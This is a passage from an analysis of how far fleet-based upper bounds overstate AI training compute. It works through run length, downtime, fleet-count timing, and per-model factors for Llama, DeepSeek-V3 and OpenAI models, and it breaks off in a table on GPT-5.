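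Sevilla and colleagues assume that the developer buys its chips. A developer that rents chips by the hour has a reason to wait as long as possible and then train briefly on a very large number of them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware, but a company that has committed to pay for capacity in advance saves little by leaving it unused.

### Whether developers choose lengths this way

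Critics tested the model in 2023 against 95 past training runs and found little sign that developers reason this way. The GPUs were on average two and a half years behind the newest available, which is hard to explain if developers delay runs to get better chips. In nearly every year, longer runs did not use worse chips than shorter ones, as they should have if running longer meant settling for older hardware. New generations of chips arrive every one or two years, so starting a few months later usually doesn't change which chips a developer can use. A company also keeps its chips after a run, so buying them shortly before the deadline is less wasteful than the model implies. Researchers at EleutherAI, a group that trains open models, told the critics that they didn't plan around future hardware because it was too hard to predict.

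The critics still considered most of the upper limits plausible, because the longest run in their data had lasted six months. Epoch AI conceded that developers mostly weigh the gain from further training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. It still expects a limit of about a year to hold as long as chips and algorithms keep improving at their past rate.

That seems right as an explanation of the maximum length of a run, which applies whether or not developers do the calculation. If a run took two years, a competitor that started much later could produce a better model for the same money. But this reasoning explains little about why runs last three months rather than nine, because a nine-month run would produce a better model than a three-month run finishing on the same date. Developers more likely keep runs short to avoid releasing late, and two recent decisions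 fit that explanation. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI extended the post-training of a smaller model because competition left no time for a larger, months-long pre-training run.

In the second decision, Anthropic moved its next pre-training run from November to January to improve security and alignment, according to an announcement by Amodei quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If so, a developer would need a large gain to justify adding five or six months to a 90-day run. Anthropic also chose the new start date for reasons unrelated to compute per dollar.

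### Have runs become longer since 2025?

Epoch AI's list has no frontier language model newer than Grok 3, so the evidence for 2026 is indirect. Releases have become more frequent. Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) notes that GPT-5.5 came out in April, one week after Anthropic's latest model. Frequent releases don't require short pre-training runs, because several releases can share one base model. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, write that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o's base model and improved them with more reinforcement learning.

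GPT-5.5 was OpenAI's first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5*. The two releases were 14 months apart. A nine-month pre-training run would fit in that gap, but the gap isn't evidence that one took place. Public information doesn't show whether the largest runs have become longer or shorter.

The end of a training run is also less clear than it used to be. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives a timeline for the Allen Institute for AI's open model. Pre-training took about 47 days, the first nine or so on 512 H100s and most of the rest on 1,024. Post-training took another nine days, including at least one lost to instability. After the release, the team continued the best reinforcement learning run for 21 days on 224 GPUs and published the result as Olmo 3.1.

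Counting the 21 days of the last stage lengthens the run by more than a third, from 56 days to 77, but those days added only about 4,700 chip-days, or 8% of what a cluster of 1,024 GPUs provides in 56 days. Multiplying all 1,024 GPUs by 77 days would therefore overstate the last stage's compute more than fourfold.

When the length of a frontier model's training run is unknown, 90 to 100 days is still the best-documented guess for pre-training. A strict upper limit on the run's compute should assume a longer run. Over 8.6 months, Epoch AI's limit, an H100 at 40% utilisation can do about 9 × 10²¹ FLOP in 16-bit, almost three times the 90-day figure. A cautious analyst would allow a full year.

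### Time lost to failures

The chips do no useful training for some hours of a run. *MoFa* (2025), a method for predicting how long pre-training will take, divides this time into starting the job, recovering from faults and saving checkpoints. A checkpoint is a stored copy of the model and whatever else the software needs to resume training. After a failure, the run goes back to the last checkpoint and repeats the work done since. Saving checkpoints more often reduces the work repeated after each failure but takes more time overall.

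*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's pre-training job stopped 466 times over 54 days on about 16,000 GPUs, or once every 2.8 hours. Meta had planned 47 of these stops, for example to upgrade firmware or change the training data. It attributed about 78% of the other 419 to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. GPU problems accounted for 58.7% of the unplanned stops, or about one every five hours. Automated systems handled nearly all the interruptions, and engineers had to do significant work only three times.

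Despite interruptions, more than 90% of the elapsed time in Meta's run went into useful training, so each stop lost less than 17 minutes on average. Erben and colleagues cite a 1% loss from breakdowns, but Meta's figure is consistent with a loss of up to 10% from interruptions of all kinds.

*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the length of Llama 3's pre-training as 54 days, but those days were only part of the run. Epoch AI's list has 89 days. A matched bound calculated over 54 days instead of 89 would be 39% too low.

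ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, has reduced the loss further. Wan and colleagues report that up to 97% of the time was productive in a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs. Their system keeps tested spare machines ready and saves a checkpoint after every update, which adds less than 0.9% overhead. When a fault produces a clear error message, the software detects it in about a minute and finds the responsible machine in 2 to 15 minutes. Faults without an error message take much longer to trace. Engineers once needed more than eight hours of testing to find GPUs that were returning wrong results.

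Many interruptions are deliberate. On ByteDance's platform, engineers stopped jobs 9,582 times in three months to change code or data, and these stops made up 17% of all incidents. In one 10-day period, a job on 1,000 GPUs restarted 28 times, and its utilisation rose as the engineers improved the software.

Older runs lost more time. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, counts over 40 interruptions in two weeks when Meta trained OPT-175B on 992 GPUs, and mentions a case in which failures consumed 56% of the total time. Failure rates also vary widely within one company. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a Meta figure of 7.9 hours between failures for a job on 1,024 GPUs. At that rate, each GPU would cause a failure about every 11 months, compared with about every five years in the Llama 3 run. This makes the Google simulation's assumption of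 one failure per chip per year look less pessimistic than the Llama 3 run alone did.

Lost time of 3% to 10% barely changes a compute bound based on fleet size, but an analyst can easily subtract it twice. Llama 3 ran at 41% utilisation on 16,000 GPUs while it was training. If a tenth of the elapsed time was unproductive, average utilisation over the whole period was about 37%. A utilisation figure calculated by dividing the model's total compute by the chips' maximum possible compute over the elapsed time already accounts for the lost time.

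### Counting the fleet at the wrong date

A fleet count taken after a training run includes chips the company didn't have during the run. If the fleet grows by a factor of *r* every year and the count comes *m* months after the run, the bound is too high by a factor of r^(m/12). For a fleet that triples every year, the count overstates the number of chips by a factor of 1.3 after three months, 1.7 after six months and 3 after a year.

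Suppose a company with such a fleet trains a model from January to March, and an analyst uses the number of chips the company owns at the end of December. The fleet grows 2.6-fold in the ten and a half months between the middle of the run and the count. If the analyst also assumes the run lasted a full year, the bound rises by another factor of four. Together, the two errors overstate the run's compute by a factor of almost 11, even if the run used every chip the company owned at the time at 40% utilisation.

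A fleet that triples in a year is a realistic example. Epoch AI's *AI chip production* estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's capacity grew around fourfold in both 2024 and 2025. Growth may be slowing. Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If the growth of whole fleets slowed to 2.5-fold a year, a count taken six months late would overstate the number of chips by a factor of 1.6, instead of 1.7 for a fleet that triples.

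Even a run that lasted all year couldn't have used the year-end fleet throughout. A fleet that triples over a year at a constant percentage growth rate has, on average, 61% of the chips it has at the end.

A model's release date is a poor substitute for its training date, especially when the model builds on an older base. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025. If Kourabi and Patel are right that GPT-5 uses GPT-4o's base model, its pre-training happened before May 2024. At fourfold annual growth, OpenAI's capacity would have increased almost sixfold between the two releases. A bound on GPT-5's training compute should therefore combine the older fleet for pre-training with the newer one for the later reinforcement learning.

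Using a chip count from too early causes the opposite error. If a fleet triples in a year and an analyst uses the previous year's count, a run on 40% of the current chips would exceed the matched bound by a fifth, and a truthful report would look impossible. The count at the end of the run is safer because it includes any chips the developer added during the run. For a fleet that triples every year, this count is only about 14% higher than the average over a 90-day run.

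## Models with published chip counts: Llama 3.1, Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3

Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek have published the number of GPUs and GPU-hours used to train some of their models. Outsiders know much less about how many chips each company owns, so most of the uncertainty in the overstatement factors below comes from that number, especially for DeepSeek. The bounds use 16-bit speed unless stated otherwise.

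### Llama 3.1 405B

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Meta used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to pre-train its largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. The usual estimate of 6 FLOP per parameter per token gives the same total (6 × 4.05 × 10¹¹ × 1.56 × 10¹³ ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵).

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,384 H100s. Its model card, which Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* reproduces, lists 30.84 million H100-hours for the 405B model and another 8.5 million for the two smaller models in the family. On 16,384 GPUs, 30.84 million GPU-hours would take 1,882 hours, or 78 days. Epoch AI's list of training times gives 89 days for this run. Meta also had a configuration for 8,192 GPUs, and using it for about three weeks would account for the 11-day difference. The difference could also be time lost to interruptions, if the GPU-hour count left that out.

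The GPU-hours also give the average utilisation:

3.8 × 10²⁵ ÷ (30.84 × 10⁶ × 3,600 × 989 × 10¹²) ≈ 35%

Meta reports 38% to 43% utilization while the job was running. If the GPU-hours include interruptions, those explain much of the gap. The GPU-hours may also include post-training, which the FLOP figure leaves out.

With 829,000 H100e, Epoch AI's estimate for Meta at the end of 2024, and 1.25 × 10²² FLOP per H100 in a year, the annual bound is:

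829,000 × 1.25 × 10²² ≈ 1.03 × 10²⁸ FLOP

That is about 270 times the compute of the run. Limiting the same fleet to 78 days lowers the bound to 2.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 58 times the run. The annual factor breaks down as follows:

- **Chips:** 829,000 ÷ 16,384 ≈ 51
- **Time:** 365 days ÷ 78 days ≈ 4.7
- **Utilisation:** 40% ÷ 35% ≈ 1.2

Put differently, the whole year-end fleet could have supplied the run's GPU-hours in about 37 hours.

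### Meta's fleet during the run

Llama 3.1's training run should be compared with Meta's fleet in the first half of 2024, not at year-end. The model's training data ends in December 2023, and Meta released it in July 2024 after six rounds of post-training, so most of the pre-training must have happened in those six months. Meta has not published the number of chips in its fleet for that period.

One way to estimate Meta's fleet in early 2024 is to work back from Epoch AI's estimate of about 400,000 H100e in mid-2024, which the data-graphics site Voronoi reproduces. Epoch AI based its estimates on Nvidia's revenue since early 2022 and each buyer's share of it. Nvidia earned $111 billion from data centres between early 2022 and mid-2024, 56% of it by the end of January 2024 and 76% by the end of April. If Meta's share stayed constant, the company owned about 224,000 H100e at the end of January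 and 306,000 at the end of April.

Estimates from the market research firm Omdia suggest a similar number. *Nvidia sold half a million H100 AI GPUs in Q3* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Meta bought up to 150,000 H100s in 2023, and Fortune (2024) gives about 224,000 Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H100, for 2024. If the 2024 purchases arrived evenly over the year, Meta had about 225,000 Hopper chips by the end of April. It also had older GPUs, so a total of 300,000 H100e is plausible.

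The matched bound for a fleet of 300,000 is:

300,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.40 × 78 days ≈ 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This is 21 times the compute of the run. The factor would be 16 with the January fleet and 28 with the mid-2024 fleet. If chips took a quarter to install, the January count is the better estimate of what was running in April. Assuming 89 days instead of 78 would raise the central factor from 21 to 24. All of these factors are far below 58, the result for the year-end fleet over 78 days.

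The year-end count is less certain than Epoch AI's range suggests. In March 2024, Meta (2024) announced that it was aiming for 350,000 H100s by the end of the year, as part of a total equivalent to nearly 600,000 H100s. Epoch AI reads this plan as the purchase of about 340,000 Hopper chips during 2024. The Next Platform, a trade publication on large computer systems, also treated the 350,000 as new purchases and added them to those of 2023, for a total of about half a million H100s. But Tom's Hardware's *Meta will have 350,000 of Nvidia's fastest AI GPUs* quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as describing infrastructure that would include 350,000 H100s by the end of the year. That sounds like a total, which would also fit Omdia's figures for Meta's purchases, which add up to 374,000 over the two years.

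Meta's forecast of 600,000 H100e is well below Epoch AI's estimate of 829,000. Epoch AI notes that the forecast matches its estimate for Meta's Nvidia chips alone, about 603,000. Its total also includes 220,000 H100e from AMD, although Meta's plans already included AMD chips. Epoch AI's total counts chips sold, whereas Meta may have meant chips in operation, which Epoch AI puts at 562,000 H100e. Using 600,000 would lower the annual bound from 270 times the run's compute to about 200 times.

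### One cluster instead of the fleet

Counting the chips in one cluster gives a much tighter limit on a run's compute than counting the whole fleet. Meta (2024) described two clusters of 24,576 GPUs each, and Llama 3.1 405B used up to two-thirds of a cluster that size. At 40% utilisation, all 24,576 GPUs could have done 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 78 days, only 1.7 times the compute of the run.

Meta doesn't explain why it left out a third of the cluster. One possible reason is how it divided each batch. Each complete copy of the model occupied 128 GPUs, so 16,384 GPUs held 128 copies. A full batch of 16 million tokens contained 2,048 texts, or 16 per copy. The whole cluster would have held 192 copies, and 2,048 texts can't be divided evenly among them. Another possible reason is that the links between the cluster's eight groups of GPUs were oversubscribed 1:7, so a larger job would have relied more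 on the part of the network with the least bandwidth.

Other experiments for Llama 3 used little compute by comparison. To choose the model's size, Meta trained a series of small models with between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP each. The final run used about 3,800 times as much compute as the largest of these.

### Llama 4: 32,000 GPUs or 100,000?

When Meta announced Llama 4 in April 2025, it said it was pre-training the largest model, Behemoth, on 32,000 GPUs in 8-bit precision, at 390 teraFLOP/s per GPU. The training data for the Llama 4 family exceeded 30 trillion tokens. Lockwood writes in *Llama 4* that Behemoth had two trillion parameters, 288 billion of them active, and that Meta dropped the model before release because it performed poorly.

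If Behemoth trained on 30 trillion tokens, its compute was:

6 × 2.88 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10¹³ ≈ 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is about a third more compute than training Llama 3.1 405B took. At 390 teraFLOP/s each, 32,000 GPUs would need 48 days, or about 37 million GPU-hours, to do it without interruptions.

Behemoth's speed per GPU was surprisingly low for 8-bit training, at 20% of the H100's 8-bit peak, or 39% of its 16-bit peak. Meta had already reached 400 teraFLOP/s in 16-bit with Llama 3, so the switch to 8-bit did not make each GPU faster. Behemoth is a mixture-of-experts model, unlike Llama 3.1 405B, and the extra traffic between experts may have used up the gain from lower precision, though Meta gives no breakdown. The bound's 16-bit ceiling was still high enough for this 8-bit run.

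The training data for the released Llama 4 models ends in August 2024, so the end-2024 fleet of 829,000 H100e is a reasonable match for the family. That fleet's annual bound is 200 times Behemoth's compute, and its matched bound, over 48 days, is 26 times. Across Epoch AI's range for the fleet's size, the matched factor would be between 21 and 33.

The token count is the weakest input, because 30 trillion is the size of the Llama 4 family's data and Behemoth may have trained on a different number. Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, another reproduced model card, lists about 22 trillion for Maverick, one of the two smaller models that Meta released. With 22 trillion tokens, Behemoth's compute would fall to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the annual factor would rise to about 270. The matched factor would stay at 26, because the run would also be shorter.

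Li and colleagues, engineers at Meta, describe much larger jobs, from Llama 4 on, that spanned multiple buildings and used more than 100,000 GPUs. They base their simulations on "the 100K GPUs training job", which suggests a single job rather than many small ones.

A 100,000-GPU job running for 90 days at Behemoth's speed per GPU would do 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, six times Behemoth's estimated compute. The matched factor for such a run would be about 8 and the annual factor 34. But Meta has not disclosed any Llama 4 model trained with that much compute. The two released models, Scout and Maverick, took 5.0 million and 2.38 million H100-hours in pre-training. Adding Behemoth's estimated 37 million brings the total to about 44 million, which 100,000 GPUs could supply in less than 19 days.

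Both statements can therefore be true, but they can't both describe a months-long run of Behemoth. Meta may have used the larger number of GPUs for only part of the pre-training, or for a model it never announced. Some of the jobs may have come after Llama 4, since the engineers wrote in May 2026. Epoch AI notes that Meta may not have used its whole 100,000-GPU cluster for a full training run. The 32,000 figure is better for calculating Behemoth's factor because Meta gave it specifically for that model, along with a measured speed. The 100,000 figure is better evidence of what Meta was able to run.

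The gap was much wider for the models people could download. Maverick has 17 billion active parameters, so its training compute was about 6 × 1.7 × 10¹⁰ × 2.2 × 10¹³ ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The annual bound on Meta's end-2024 fleet is 4,600 times that. Utilisation was about 26%, well below Llama 3.1 405B's, but most of the gap comes from the small size of the run. Scout and Maverick together used less than a quarter of the GPU-hours of Llama 3.1 405B, although Meta's fleet had grown considerably since that run.

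### DeepSeek-V3

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a much smaller run in more detail. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token, and DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The company used a cluster of 2,048 H800s, the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China.

| Stage | H800-hours |
|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 |
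| Post-training | 5,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 |

Pre-training DeepSeek-V3 took 6 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰ active parameters × 1.48 × 10¹³ tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The total of 2.788 million GPU-hours corresponds to 57 days on 2,048 GPUs, including 54 days of pre-training. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit, and pre-training averaged 35% of the GPUs' peak 16-bit throughput, or 17% of their 8-bit peak.

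The run's cost, $5.576 million at $2 per GPU-hour, attracted more attention than its compute. DeepSeek stated that this figure excluded earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. Post-training also used outputs from a reasoning model in DeepSeek's R1 series, and the table has no separate entry for training that model.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares DeepSeek-V3's 2.788 million H800-hours with Llama 3.1 405B's 30.84 million H100-hours and notes that some people doubt DeepSeek's figures. The published numbers are at least consistent with each other. Llama took 11.1 times as many GPU-hours and 11.6 times as many FLOP, and both runs averaged about 35% utilisation. DeepSeek-V3 trained on nearly as many tokens as Llama, but it took far fewer GPU-hours because it used only about an eleventh as many parameters for each token, not because its training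 was unusually fast.

This check shows that if DeepSeek used far more GPU-hours than it reported, then either its utilisation was unusually low or it did more training than it reported. The check can't confirm the number of tokens, which nobody outside the company can count.

### The dispute over DeepSeek's fleet

DeepSeek's technical report describes only the cluster that trained the model. The best-known outside estimate of the company's total fleet comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which believed that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Hopper GPUs and was confident that it had invested more than $500 million in GPUs. That sum is consistent with the $5.576 million, which covers only the notional rent of 2,048 GPUs for two months.

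The 50,000 GPUs were not all H100s. heise online's *DeepSeek* breaks down the SemiAnalysis estimate, with 10,000 older A100s included:

| Chips | Number | H100e at 16-bit |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | about 3,200 |
| H100, from the grey market | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| H800 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| H20 | 30,000 | about 4,300 |
| Total | 60,000 | about 27,400 |

The H20s make up half of the chips but less than a sixth of the computing power. Excluding the A100s, the remaining 50,000 chips, all Hoppers, are equivalent to about 24,000 H100s. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, said in a television interview that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s, which would be about twice as much computing power. heise online suggests that he may have confused the H100 with the whole Hopper generation.

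Even the lower total may exceed what DeepSeek could use for V3. The chips came through its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, and TechSpot reports that the two companies share them. TechSpot also says many of the H20s were on order, so some were probably not available in late 2024. But leaving out all the H20s would only lower the total to about 23,000 H100e.

The H100s matter more but are harder to check, because US export rules barred their sale to China and they don't appear in Nvidia's reported sales there. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China in 2024 and 2025, compared with a median of 400,000 H100e in official Nvidia sales since 2022. Ten thousand H100s would be a small part of the smuggled total, so it is plausible that DeepSeek had them, but the estimate isn't evidence that it did.

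For a run of 57 days, one H100 or H800 at 40% utilisation does about 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP. Multiplying by each possible fleet gives very different overstatement factors for the same run:

| Assumed fleet | H100e | Annual factor | Matched factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training cluster alone | 2,048 | 8 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 H800s | 10,000 | 38 | 6 |
| The SemiAnalysis estimate without grey-market H100s | 17,400 | 66 | 10 |
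| The full SemiAnalysis estimate | 27,400 | 104 | 16 |
| Wang's 50,000 H100s | 50,000 | 190 | 30 |

The matched factor ranges from 1.2 to 30, and all of that variation comes from the inventory. The published run fixes the compute, duration and utilisation, so doubling the inventory doubles the factor. If an analyst can't say whether DeepSeek had 10,000 or 50,000 H100e, the factor has a fivefold uncertainty, however precisely the run is known.

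Earlier spending data offer a rough way to judge which fleet estimate is more likely. The largest run took about 6% of a year's compute spending at OpenAI and 7% at MiniMax. If V3 took a similar share at DeepSeek, the company used an average of about 4,500 to 5,300 H100s over the year. If the full SemiAnalysis fleet was in use all year, V3 took little more than 1% of its compute. High-Flyer's own use, late deliveries and other DeepSeek models could explain such a low share, and two companies are a small sample. Still, the calculation is a reason to doubt that DeepSeek had all 27,400 H100e available throughout 2024.

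### The factors compared

In the central estimates, the largest runs used about 4% to 8% of the chips their companies owned at the time. Llama 3.1 405B used about 5.5%, Behemoth 3.9% and DeepSeek-V3 7.5%. These shares may be less similar than they appear, because DeepSeek's would be 20% if it had only 10,000 H800s. Meta also needed many of its chips for recommender systems, so a company that only developed language models might use a larger share for its biggest run.

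Using a full year instead of the run's own duration multiplies each factor by a further 4.7 to 7.6. Utilisation makes little difference for the three largest runs, since all of them achieved 33% to 39% of the 16-bit peak. Using the 8-bit peak would double both of Behemoth's factors and nearly double DeepSeek-V3's, which fall short of doubling because the A100 has no 8-bit floating-point mode.

The table gives the fleet size closest in time to each run, with the factors for other plausible fleet sizes in parentheses. Meta hasn't published how many GPUs it used for Maverick, so the matched factor for that model is unknown.

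| Model | Compute (FLOP) | Chips in the run | Fleet (H100e) | Annual factor | Matched factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 16,384 | 300,000 | 98 (74–131) | 21 (16–28) |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | 5.2 × 10²⁵ | 32,000 | 829,000 | 200 (158–253) | 26 (21–33) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | not published | 829,000 | 4,600 (3,700–5,800) | unknown |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2,048 | 27,400 | 104 (38–190) | 16 (6–30) |

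## Models with estimated compute: GPT-4, GPT-4.5, GPT-5, Gemini and Grok

Outsiders often estimate the compute of closed models, such as those from OpenAI, Google and xAI, by multiplying the reported size of the training cluster by the length of the run. Such an estimate can't independently test a bound that also comes from counting chips.

Suppose an analyst knows that a run used 50,000 of a developer's 200,000 chips for 90 days, and assumes 40% utilisation. The matched bound applies the same duration and utilisation to all 200,000 chips. Chip speed, duration and utilisation cancel out, so the overstatement factor is 200,000 ÷ 50,000 = 4. If the run's utilisation was actually 20%, the bound would overstate its compute by a factor of 8, but the comparison would still give 4. The comparison can never give less than 1, because a cluster can't have more chips than the fleet it belongs to. The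 factor depends only on the share of the fleet used in the run, so it isn't evidence that the FLOP estimate is right.

### What the estimates rest on

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its database of AI models, describes three methods for estimating training compute. Epoch prefers to count operations from the number of parameters and the amount of training data, which is possible for Llama and DeepSeek. If a developer keeps those numbers secret, Epoch multiplies the number of chips, the training time and each chip's peak speed by an assumed utilisation, typically 30% to 50%. If the hardware is unknown too, Epoch fits a curve to the benchmark scores of models with known compute and uses it to estimate how much compute a new model's score would normally require.

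The benchmark method comes closest to an independent check because it needs no chip count, but it is rough. Epoch AI tested it by hiding the known compute of several models and estimating it from their benchmark scores. The average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high, and the one for Llama 3.1 405B was about a third too low. Epoch doesn't use the method for reasoning models, which can score higher by doing more computation when they answer.

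Some estimates also rely directly on knowledge of the developer's fleet. To find models above 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch reviewed releases from companies it knew had enough hardware. It gives no compute figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 or o1, but places all four above the threshold, partly because of the chips available to Google DeepMind and OpenAI. This is a reasonable way to compile a list, but comparing those models with the same companies' fleets would be circular, because the fleets were already used to classify them.

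### GPT-4

GPT-4 is usually said to have been trained on about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes these figures to leaked data that SemiAnalysis analysed. Epoch AI estimates the training compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the hardware and duration. An A100 peaks at 312 teraFLOP/s in 16-bit, so 25,000 of them could do at most 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 95 days. The estimate implies about 33% utilisation.

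Epoch gives this estimate two different precision labels. Its list of large models grades GPT-4 "low-precision", the middle of three grades. The Epoch AI guide uses GPT-4 as its example of a speculative estimate, a category whose 90% interval extends a factor of 31 in each direction. An error that large seems unlikely if the leak is roughly accurate, but the estimate depends entirely on the leak.

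To find the matched factor, an analyst needs OpenAI's fleet in the middle of 2022. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman says that GPT-4 finished training in about August of that year, some seven months before its release. OpenAI's earliest capacity figure is the 0.2 gigawatts it reported for the end of 2023. (OpenAI rents its chips, so its fleet here means the rented one.)

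The share of OpenAI's chips used to train GPT-4 can be estimated from power capacity. An A100 draws about 930 watts, including its share of the server and other equipment, so the 25,000 used for GPT-4 needed about 23 megawatts. If OpenAI's capacity tripled every year before 2024, as it did afterwards, the company had about 38 megawatts in July 2022. If it doubled every year, the company had about 71. GPT-4 would then have used between a third and three-fifths of OpenAI's chips, and the matched bound would be 2 to 4 times the run's compute.

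Using the wrong date would greatly change the result. The 0.2 gigawatts of late 2023 could have powered 68,000 H100e if all the chips were A100s, or 138,000 if all were H100s. If that fleet had run for a full year, the annual bound would be 40 to 80 times GPT-4's compute.

### GPT-4.5

For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI had better evidence about the cluster than about the model. It estimates that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. It based the cluster size on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, and on a third party's estimate. Epoch AI thinks the run probably began in May 2024 and ended in September. OpenAI has confirmed that it used more than one cluster, so images of a single site may miss some of the chips.

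The middle of both ranges is about 63,000 H100s for 122 days. At 40% utilisation they would do:

63,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.40 × 122 days ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP

If the errors in cluster size and duration are independent, there is roughly an 80% chance that the chip-days correspond to between 1.5 × 10²⁶ and 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP at that utilisation.

OpenAI's fleet in mid-2024 was probably about 200,000 H100e. This assumes the fleet grew at a constant percentage rate during 2024, from around 100,000 to Epoch AI's estimate of 384,000. The starting figure is the middle of the range that 0.2 gigawatts of power could support at the end of 2023. Using a higher end-of-2024 estimate of 506,000, which is based on OpenAI's spending, gives about 225,000 for mid-2024.

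The matched bound is therefore 2 times the run's compute if the cluster had 100,000 H100s, 5 times if it had 40,000, and about 3 times near the middle of that range. This is the circular case, in which the factor is only the fleet size divided by the cluster size.

A factor of 2 would mean that OpenAI committed half its chips to one run for months. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that tying up about half of OpenAI's GPUs for three months "would be pretty irresponsible". He was discussing a hypothetical run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 2025, when serving users took about half of OpenAI's compute. Serving users took only about a quarter in 2024, which left more room for a large run, but his objection still makes the upper end of the cluster range less likely.

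#### Why the run was still a small part of the year's spending

GPT-4.5's training run accounted for 6% of OpenAI's 2024 compute spending, which implies that the year's compute was 17 times the run's. That is much smaller than the run's one-third share of the chips, largely because the run lasted only part of the year. A third of the chips for a third of the year is about 11% of the year's chip-hours, which makes the annual bound about 9.5 times the run's compute.

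The remaining factor of almost two comes from the price. Epoch's central cost of $390 million assumes about $2.12 per H100-hour. But if OpenAI rented an average of 200,000 H100e in 2024, its $6.8 billion bill comes to almost $4 per hour. Perhaps OpenAI paid more than the market price, or the bill covered more than accelerators. The run would then have cost more than $390 million and taken more than 6% of the bill. OpenAI may instead have had more chips than its reported power suggests. At $2.12 an hour, the bill would have paid for an average of 366,000 H100e, and the matched factor would be about 6 instead of 3.

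#### A much lower estimate from benchmarks

Epoch's list of large models puts GPT-4.5's training compute at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, apparently based on benchmark scores. That is a quarter of the hardware-based estimate, and it would raise the matched factor from about 3 to 13. The gap is within the benchmark method's known error, so the scores don't refute the hardware-based estimate.

The hardware estimate is more believable. With 63,000 H100s running for 122 days, a total of 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP would mean utilisation below 10%. Even the smallest cluster and shortest duration in Epoch's ranges would imply only 21%. GPT-4.5's scores are also a poor guide to its size, because the benchmark method underestimates the compute of any model that performs poorly for its size. Transformer describes the model's release as widely seen as disappointing, and You believes OpenAI thought it was worse at coding than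 a smaller model from Anthropic.

Even so, the true figure may be well below 2.6 × 10²⁶. In its 2025 article on GPT-5, Epoch AI uses $200 million as a round number for GPT-4.5's pre-training, but in a note to the article it expects the cost to be slightly below Grok 4's $500 million. At $2 an hour and 40% utilisation, $200 million would buy about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million about 3.6 × 10²⁶.

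### GPT-5

GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5, although OpenAI's fleet had grown about fourfold between the two runs. Epoch AI considers the drop in compute very likely but the exact numbers uncertain. Estimates of GPT-5's compute are less well supported than even the leaked figures for GPT-4.

The evidence that GPT-5 was smaller comes from how OpenAI trained it. Until 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. New reinforcement learning methods then made extra post-training much more useful. Epoch AI roughly estimates that a developer could use them to reach the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training. In its example, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training would match $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of the old post-training. Competition probably left OpenAI too little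 time to apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5.

Estimating GPT-5's training compute requires assumptions. If the model builds on GPT-4o's base, as Kourabi and Patel write, its pre-training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Epoch's benchmark-based estimate for GPT-4o. If reinforcement learning used the same amount, the total was about 7.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That amount of reinforcement learning is high compared with OpenAI's earlier reasoning models, for which Epoch assumed 1% to 30% of the base model's compute, but developers were increasing reinforcement learning compute very quickly.

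Steady growth between the two year-end estimates puts OpenAI's fleet at about 820,000 H100e in mid-2025. Over 90 days, the matched bound is 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP:

| Assumption about GPT-5 | Compute | Matched factor |
|---|---|---|
| The same compute as GPT-4.5 | 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 10 |
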